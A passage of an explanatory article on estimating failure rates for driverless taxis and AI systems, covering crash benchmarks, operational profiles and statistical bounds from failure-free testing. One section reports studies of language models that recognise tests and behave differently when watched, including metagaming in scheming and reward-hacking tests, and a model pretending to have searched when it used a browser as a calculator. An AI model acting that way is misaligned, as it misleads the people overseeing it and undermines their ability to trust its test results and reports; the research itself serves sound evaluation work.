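A national average can be a poor benchmark for a single city. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. The national rate is about three times Boston's and a third of Memphis's. Crash rates also vary within a city, and taxis spread their miles across it differently from other cars.

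Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, estimated how often humans would crash if they drove where Waymo drives. (All five researchers worked at Waymo.) They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated

adjusted human rate = Σ mₛ · λₛ ÷ Σ mₛ, summed over all cells s,

where λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s and mₛ is the number of miles that Waymo drove there.

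Suppose humans have three crashes per million miles in a quiet district and nine in a busy one. If they drive 75% of their miles in the quiet district, they average 4.5. For a taxi fleet that drives only 25% of its miles there, the human benchmark adjusted to the fleet's mix of miles is 7.5. If the fleet has six crashes per million miles, its rate is a third higher than the human average but a fifth lower than the adjusted benchmark.

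In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38 (90% confidence interval 1.35 to 1.41). The factor was 1.14 in the county that contains Phoenix and 1.21 in Los Angeles. For serious injuries in Los Angeles it was 0.99 (interval 0.91 to 1.07), so the adjustment doesn't always favour Waymo.

The factor changes as a service grows. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset neighbourhood, where humans crash less often than in the areas it added later. The factor was then below 1. More recently, the San Francisco injury benchmark fell from 7.47 per million miles, in the figures that Waymo published through December 2025, to the 6.71 in the table. Waymo describes the underlying human data the same way both times, so the benchmark probably fell because the taxis moved into safer parts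 of the Bay Area.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect from time of day. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers, whose rate of police-reported crashes in those hours was 1.25 times their average. Adjusting for time alone raised the benchmark by 7%. The researchers couldn't adjust for place and time together because they had no human mileage data broken down by both.

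Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later did this with more detailed traffic data in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Matching place, hour and day multiplied the human benchmarks by 1.41 to 1.71. Across 127 million miles, Waymo's rate was below the adjusted benchmark by 82% for injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% for airbag deployments (80% to 93%) and 90% for serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%). Without the adjustment, its injury crash rate would still be roughly 69% to 75% below the benchmark.

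Whether to match by hour depends on the decision. Only 1.5% of human miles fall between midnight and 4 am, when the human crash rate is two to six times the average. Waymo attributes the danger to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Careful drivers face some of this danger too, because darkness affects everyone and a drunk driver may hit them, but part of the higher benchmark comes from drunk drivers' own mistakes. A city that wants to know how many injuries the taxis prevent should include drunk drivers if the taxis replace some of their trips. A sober passenger who could drive home instead should expect a smaller benefit.

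### Which cars and which humans

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) concluded that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endanger people about 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. Both could be right, because Bloomberg's title covers all autonomous vehicles, not just Waymo's. Bloomberg's examples include a taxi from another company, Cruise, that dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco in 2023. Nobody can calculate crash rates for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains.

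The Argument quotes Henry Liu, one of Bloomberg's experts, as saying he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has since supplied an independent one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

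The 35% result for San Francisco is far below Waymo's 90%, though Waymo's figure counts only injury crashes and covers more miles. The human benchmark may explain some of the gap. If IIHS's figure reflects the whole city, applying Chen and colleagues' factor of 1.38 would raise the 35% to about 53%. They also warn that some Californian police agencies record only some non-injury crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

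IIHS used judgment to select crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written rule to similar reports from all companies. Jang classed 26.8% of crashes as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the overall reduction would be about 60% instead of 68%.

Jang also shows how a filter can change the population. In the federal crash data, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type for a driverless car, while Cruise enters a remote operator. Selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. A researcher could easily present the result as a finding about driverless cars in general.

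Another difference is that driverless taxis have no occupants to injure when they travel between fares. About 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved empty cars. In a sample of the more severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The share for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These shares measure how harmful crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of its advantage over human drivers.

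Waymo's totals also combine many software versions. This gives more data, but a passenger tomorrow will ride with one version, perhaps a new one.

A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are chosen. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than the average driver is too low a standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter ones. The first is a driver who is always attentive and never impaired. The second is safety researcher Phil Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adapts to the situation. A careful driver might slow down outside a school before any child appears, whereas a merely attentive driver might only react quickly once one does.

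Waymo defends the average by arguing that it shows how the taxis change existing road safety. It adds that the crash rate of unimpaired drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Data do exist for some narrower groups, and limiting the comparison to newer cars hardly changed the result. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than for the latest models.

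Professional drivers are another possible comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, automated cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. The same cars crashed less often than human drivers did according to two other estimates, so even a well-defined group of humans may not have one agreed crash rate.

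### Settling the classes before testing

Anyone making a claim should first name the decision it is meant to support. For the driverless taxi, the decision might be whether to operate in heavy rain in a new city. The overall rate from the old city isn't enough to decide that, however many trips it includes.

The next step is to list the features that change the risk, using engineers' knowledge of causes and records of earlier failures. Rain, darkness, type of road and software version are obvious candidates. The operator must be able to recognise a feature in time to act on it. A dispatcher can't use the class "trips on which rain blinds the camera", though it would be very informative, if the blinding is discovered only afterwards. The author can then combine classes until each is likely to contain enough trips to be useful.

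The results should give a rate for each class as well as the total, with the number of trips and failures behind it. For ten million trips by the taxi, the report might look like this:

| Class | Trips | Collisions | Rate per trip | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,900,000 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Heavy rain | 100,000 | 9 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
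| All trips | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

A reader in a wetter city can recalculate the total from the first two rows by substituting the local share of heavy rain, which has to come from an operational profile.

The author should fix the classes before seeing any results. Otherwise, if all nine collisions in the rain happened near roadworks, a developer could redefine the service as excluding roadworks in heavy rain and report no collisions in the wet. That restriction may be sensible, but the developer can't use the old trips as evidence that it works, because it was chosen to fit them. Searching many classes can also produce false alarms. If 20 independent classes are all safe and a test wrongly flags each one 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Waymo says that it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and waits to make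 each comparison until it expects to have enough data. A pattern that appears only afterwards, such as several failures outside one school, still deserves investigation and perhaps an immediate restriction, but the estimate of its rate should come from new trips.

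## Measuring how the system will be used

To predict the taxi's collision rate in a new city, its operator needs an operational profile that gives the share of trips in heavy rain. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gave engineers a systematic way to build one, starting with the people who buy a system and working down to the tasks it performs.

### From customers to operations

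Suppose the maker of the delivery vehicle follows Musa's steps for one branch of its business.

1. Customers acquire the system. Supermarkets account for 70% of trips and pharmacies for 30%.
2. Users are the people who use it, and they may not be the buyers. Of the pharmacies' trips, 80% serve private homes and 20% serve care homes.
3. System modes are ways of running that need separate analysis. On trips to care homes, the vehicle drives itself 95% of the time and a remote operator drives it 5% of the time.
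4. Functions are tasks as the users see them. When the vehicle drives itself to a care home, it delivers medicine on 90% of trips and collects returns on 10%.
5. Operations are tasks as the finished system carries them out. For 75% of these deliveries the vehicle stops in the street, and for 25% it enters a gated yard.

Each percentage is a share of the group before it, so multiplying along the branch gives a share of all trips. Self-driven deliveries of medicine into a care home's yard make up 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 1.3%. Developers can list functions before designing anything, but testers need operations they can run.

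People, other systems and the system itself can all start an operation. The first step in *How is an Operational Profile Developed?*, a 1999 slide, is to identify all of these initiators. Its example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service in which the telephone network starts some operations. In Musa's (1999) profile of this service, 18% of operations are voice calls answered by a subscriber without a pager.

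The frequencies can come from field records or, if there are none, from estimates. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* argues that a profile with errors is still far better than none. That is reasonable when engineers use the profile to divide testing effort among features, which was one of Musa's aims, but a claim about a failure rate can require a much more accurate profile.

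### The same software with different users

If use k makes up a share wₖ of all use and fails at rate rₖ, then

overall failure rate = Σ wₖ · rₖ, summed over all uses k.

With heavy rain on 1% of trips, the taxi's collision rate was just under one in a million. In a city with heavy rain on 20% of trips, it would be

0.80 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.20 × 9 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵,

which is about eighteen times as high for the same software. Much smaller differences also matter. Every extra percentage point of heavy rain adds about 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the taxi stays within a limit of 10⁻⁶ only if heavy rain affects no more than 1.001% of trips. An estimate of "about 1%" can't settle whether it meets the limit.

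The profile matters less when a system performs about equally well in all uses. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested language models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91% of one set correctly and 55% of the other, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If the harder set's share of use rose from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's failure rate would rise from about 13% to 41%, while Sonnet's would rise only from about 11% to 15%. The researchers chose these shares for illustration.

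Users can also differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao notes that the right tone for an email depends partly on who is asking, so two people who send identical requests may get different failure rates.

### Kinds of use for images and text

Camera images and typed questions don't come with a list of operations, as a telephone service does, but engineers can group these inputs by the conditions around them. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned components, defines each combination of conditions, such as rain with high wind at night, as a "situation" and treats the failure probability within it as roughly constant. For language-model agents, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping tasks by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available.

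That paper also allows for uncertainty when the usage log is small. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which considers many possible prior beliefs about the shares instead of picking one. If mₖ of M logged uses belong to group k, the expected share of that group lies between

mₖ ÷ (M + s) and (mₖ + s) ÷ (M + s),

where s is the weight of the prior, measured in logged uses. Suppose a taxi operator has logged 500 trips, five of them in heavy rain, and sets s to 2. The expected share of heavy rain is then between 1.0% and 1.4%, and the overall collision rate is between 9.95 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. The limit of 10⁻⁶ falls inside this range. The range doesn't include the further uncertainty from which trips happened to enter the log.

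Even a correct list of tasks may leave out variation that affects failures. Zhao therefore separates how often users want something from how they express it. Suppose 90% of customers who ask a chatbot about a refund type a clear question, on which it fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% paste in a muddled email, on which it fails 5% of the time. The failure rate for refund questions is 0.59%, nearly six times what a tester would estimate from clear questions alone. Generating paraphrases doesn't correct the estimate unless the tester also knows how often real customers use each wording.

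### Dividing the input space into cells

Another approach divides all possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often inputs fall in each cell, and measures how often the model fails there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, demonstrated this with a neural network that classifies points in a square.

They made the cells small enough that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label, which gave 62,500 cells (250 × 250). To estimate each cell's share of use, they used kernel density estimation, which spreads the weight of each recorded point smoothly over its surroundings. They drew random points inside each cell and counted how many the network misclassified. The overall failure probability is the sum of each cell's share times its failure rate, as for the taxi's two kinds of weather.

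This requires a correct label for every cell. If all recorded points in a cell share a label, the method uses that label. If the labels conflict, it uses a conservative failure rate of 1. If a cell has no recorded points, it treats the network's majority answer as correct.

The cells had an average failure rate of 0.30%, but weighting them by use raised this to 0.49%, because errors clustered near the boundary between classes, where inputs were also common. The error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8%. The researchers interpret the low cell average as a sign that the network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But if the test points came from the operational profile, as the method assumes its data do, the test error estimates the same failure probability as the weighted figure. The rule for empty cells might explain some of the gap between the two.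 If the network misclassifies an entire empty cell, its majority answer is also wrong, so the method records no failures there.

The published upper bound, 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, is also doubtful. The researchers' formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.88% with the variance they report. Their bound is right only if the figure in the variance column is really a standard deviation.

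The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values, and splitting each into "dark" and "light" would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues used a second neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated frequencies in this smaller space, and examined only the most common cells. For handwritten digits, they estimated a failure probability of 3.7%, compared with a test error of 2.4%. For small colour photographs, the figures were 23.4% and 8.5%. Compression makes the frequencies easier to estimate, but testers still have to check robustness on the full images.

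The researchers suggest testing cells that cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This is cautious, but the upper bound on the failure probability can never fall below 1%. To support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the tested cells would have to cover more than 99.9999% of use.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tested a random sample of small regions around recorded images and weighted each region's result by the region's estimated frequency. They tried this on a simulated underwater robot and a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of sign. Training on deliberately altered images made the underwater robot's classifier more reliable, but it cut the ground robot's score for detecting signs correctly from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that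 might outweigh the gain in robustness.

The confidence bound does not account for errors in the estimated frequencies or in the failure rates of individual regions. The method also assumes that all small changes within a region are equally likely, whereas fog or a dirty lens changes many pixels together. However, the frequency estimates need no labels, so an operator can improve them easily by recording more images from real use.

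### Profiles from real conversations

Chatbot providers have detailed records of use, but outsiders mostly depend on summaries and surveys. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call a usage report from OpenAI the most comprehensive data on how groups of people use ChatGPT. In the survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), nearly all respondents used ChatGPT to search for information, and more than half discussed academic or scientific topics with it. These answers show what people use ChatGPT for but not how often, since someone who asked one medical question and 500 programming questions might report both topics.

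A provider can avoid listing topics by testing a new model on a random sample of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, the same grader checked real responses from the new model, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with what happened.

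The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a prohibited kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7 of the 13.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

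Differences between the simulated and real software environments contributed more to the largest errors than changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment is especially hard to copy for coding agents because their actions depend on files and online services. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the responses of the agents' tools. At first, a judge model labeled the simulated session as the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only services.

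Privacy rules also affect which conversations are sampled. Respondents to the survey on privacy norms judged whether chats should be shared mainly by conditions such as consent and the removal of personal details. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. The main study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. The study's rates may therefore be wrong for a company that builds a billing agent on the same model.

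Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat may be good enough to identify common problems, but neither source is large enough for very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

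### When a model can recognise a test

A test can have the right mix of topics and still give the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of the requests it takes for tests and 1% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of test requests, its measured failure rate is 0.19%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate in use is about 0.96%, roughly five times the measured rate. The profile has missed details that reveal a test, such as exam-style wording or an invented company name.

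Williams and colleagues measured such differences for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use, and searched the original model's written reasoning for signs of awareness. The last column below counts "metagaming", or reasoning about how others will monitor or score the model.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
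|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Other measurements also show awareness of being tested, though to different degrees. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models classified 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83, or 0.95 for agentic tasks. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that awareness rose during one training run, from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late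 one.

A model's responses don't always show whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models that could separate test prompts from real ones, yet more than 93.9% of the models' responses showed no sign of awareness. The classifiers may have partly learned differences in style between the two sets of prompts, so their success doesn't prove that the models had a concept of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in real use, but warned that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

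Evidence is mixed on how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions, while removing that reasoning could increase them. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' expressed awareness had little effect, and another in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests. Developers therefore need to measure the effect for their own model. Even a gap much smaller than one percentage point could determine whether a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ holds.

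Testing on real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested, but it can't cover every danger. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model given such a task might reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the files and tools are.

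### Checking a profile

Rare uses are easy to miss. If a log of 500 taxi trips contains none in snow, the formula for small logs, again with s = 2, still gives an expected share of up to 0.4%. If the taxi has a collision on one in 1,000 snowy trips, snow could add 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the overall rate, four times the limit. Engineers should therefore rank uses by share times failure rate. They can look for missing uses in complaints, incident reports and weather records, and check what kinds of use their privacy rules have excluded.

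One way to check for stale data is to build a profile from older records and see how well it predicts failures in newer ones. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but they suggest that the most recent conversations might give better forecasts. Recent data can also leave out some conditions. For example, a taxi operator who used only the past three months of records might miss the rainy season.

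Releasing a system can change how people use it. Suppose heavy rain falls 1% of the time, but people who would normally walk call a taxi when it rains, so demand triples. Heavy rain then accounts for 2.9% of trips, and the collision rate rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The operator could not learn this from weather records alone. Similarly, people may give a more capable chatbot harder tasks than they gave its predecessor. A gradual release lets the operator measure the new share of each kind of use before many people are exposed to the risk. The claim should also state the range of use it covers, for example a collision rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ when no more than 3% of trips are in heavy rain.

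## Bounding a failure rate by random testing

Testers can use an operational profile to draw trips or conversations at random, then count the failures. A vehicle that fails once in ten million trips will almost always complete its first thousand without a failure. But testers can calculate how high the failure rate could be before such a record would be unlikely.

### The bound from a run without failures

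Suppose the delivery vehicle fails on a share p of its trips, and each test trip is an independent draw from the profile. One trip succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trips all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the bound is

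p ≈ 3.0 ÷ n.

To support a limit of 10⁻⁶, the vehicle must complete about 3.0 million trips without a failure. At six minutes a trip, fifty vehicles driving day and night would need 250 days. Raising the confidence to 99% would take 4.6 million trips.

If the tests do produce failures, the bound is the value of p at which seeing that many or fewer has a probability of 5%. For k failures this means solving

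e^(−np) · (1 + np + … + (np)ᵏ ÷ k!) = 0.05.

| Failures | Trips needed to support 10⁻⁶ | Chance that a vehicle with a true rate of 10⁻⁷ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 74% |
| 1 or fewer | 4.7 million | 92% |
| 2 or fewer | 6.3 million | 97% |

The last column is a reason to plan for a failure or two. A vehicle with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3.0 million trips, and a test that allowed no failures would then not show that the vehicle meets the limit.

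### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the test procedure. A vehicle whose true failure rate is above 10⁻⁶ has less than a 5% chance of completing 3.0 million trips without a failure. This does not mean that a vehicle that completes them without a failure has a 95% chance of having a true failure rate below 10⁻⁶.

Suppose 1,000 detectors apply for approval. Ten have a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, and the other 990 have a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just above the limit. Each takes 3.0 million tests and passes if it has no failures. On average, about seven of the good detectors and 37 of the bad ones pass, so 83% of the approved detectors exceed the limit. If 990 detectors were good and ten bad, about 734 good ones would pass, and usually no bad ones. Every approved detector has the same test record in both cases, so the difference in results comes entirely from the prior.

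### Targets too strict to test

For a rate per hour, the same calculation gives a bound of 3.0 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Demonstrating the European Commission's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, or 68 years for fifty delivery vehicles running continuously. Demonstrating the typical flight-control requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

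In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method gets around this. They found that direct testing takes impractically long. Reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, do not remove the need for such testing.

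Another option is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that, at these levels of reliability, experiments can't show that the versions fail independently. For example, suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both must fail together less than once in a billion hours. The second version may then fail on at most one in 10,000 of the occasions when the first does. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 failures of the first version, during which the second works every time, and the first version needs 3 billion hours to fail that often.

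Testing can verify less demanding targets. To show that a nuclear protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 failure-free demands, which they can simulate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore says that engineers can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should still measure reliability where they can, because otherwise they may miss chances to reduce risk.

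### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

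without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer. If their true death rate were a fifth lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 13 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

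At least one fleet has now driven 275 million miles. Waymo's driverless total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million at the end of June, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July. By late October it had passed 300 million autonomous miles, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. Tesla's robotaxis reached 10 million in December, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes miles with a human supervisor.

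The mileage alone does not establish that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate. The 275 million figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One fatal crash raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo's data imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries through June, but its totals don't separate the fatal ones.

The national death rate is also an awkward benchmark for a city taxi service, partly because it uses a different unit. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting every crash a fleet is involved in can make it look nearly twice as dangerous as a population whose crashes are each counted once.

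The same miles support a much stronger conclusion about serious injuries, which are more common. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 0.029 per million miles. The human benchmark for the same areas is 0.21, about seven times that bound.

Kalra and Paddock wrote about evidence gathered before release, but Waymo drove most of these miles after it began carrying passengers. Waymo uses a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether a new version is ready. It later uses the crash data to check that process.

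### What the bound assumes

The calculation makes five assumptions:

1. The tests are random draws from the stated distribution.
2. They are independent.
3. The system does not change.
4. The testers fixed the stopping rule in advance.
5. The judge recognises every failure.

Suppose the taxi company tests only in dry weather, although 1% of its trips will be in heavy rain. After 3.0 million test trips without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate in dry weather is 10⁻⁶. Because the company has not tested in heavy rain, every trip in those conditions might end in a collision. The bound on the overall rate is therefore just over 1%, or about 10,000 times the limit.

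Tests that are quick to run can easily fail to be independent. The delivery vehicle's camera records 3.0 million frames in 83 hours, but those frames come from only 833 trips. If the detector fails on either all of a trip's frames or none of them, the tests amount to 833 independent draws, and the bound is 0.36% per frame instead of 10⁻⁶. Testers can avoid this by taking each frame from a different trip. Trips by different vehicles in a fleet can also be related, since vehicles on the same streets share the same weather and software.

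The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that both the system and the way people use it stay the same. If the developer updates the software monthly and spreads 3.0 million failure-free trips evenly over twelve versions, the bound of 10⁻⁶ still holds for their average failure rate. But the latest version has completed only 250,000 trips, so the bound from its own record is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

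A flexible stopping rule makes the stated confidence too high. Suppose a developer plans 3.0 million trips, extends the test to 4.7 million after one failure, and extends it again to 6.3 million after a second. Each total would be correct if it and the number of failures allowed had been fixed in advance. But the extensions give a vehicle whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 9.4%. If the developer discards every failure and restarts the count, any vehicle will eventually pass, and one with a true rate of 10⁻⁶ would need 19 million trips on average.

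### When the judge misses failures

Suppose the judge, whether a person or a program, recognises each failure with probability s and never raises a false alarm. The records then show failures at a rate of sp, and the equation for a clean record becomes

(1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.0 ÷ (sn).

If the judge misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. After 3.0 million tests in which the judge finds no failures, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Lowering it to 10⁻⁶ takes 6.0 million such tests.

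Testers can estimate s by giving the judge known failures. If the judge catches all of 30, the same method gives a 95% lower bound on s of about 0.90, which raises the bound on p by about a tenth. The two 95% bounds hold together with only 90% confidence unless the testers make each one stricter. The known failures must resemble the ones that will occur in testing. A judge that catches every rude answer from a chatbot may miss every invented refund policy, in which case s is zero for invented policies and no number of tests will detect them.

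False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures, because a person can reread the responses that a grader flags but not the millions that it passes. A grader that wrongly flags one good response in 100,000 will raise about 30 false alarms in 3.0 million, few enough to reread in an afternoon.

### Language-model failures too rare to sample

A test of 1,000 questions with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.3%. Within that bound, a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could still fail up to three million times a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting.

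In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and had each model always choose its most likely token. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each token appeared, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. In that many runs, such a token would usually never appear, and counting zero appearances would give an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than any of the selected tokens' probabilities.

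One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. In the notation used earlier for a fixed detector,

failure probability = average of F(x) · P(x) ÷ Q(x), over inputs x drawn from Q.

For example, suppose a model fails on every prompt that contains a certain word and on no others. The word appears in one prompt in ten million. If testers put it in half of their prompts, each failure gets a weight of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Half the tests fail and the rest count as zero, so the average is 10⁻⁷, the true failure rate. Testers have to find the word first, which is difficult. Wu and Hilton searched for promising inputs by calculating how much each token change would favour the target output.

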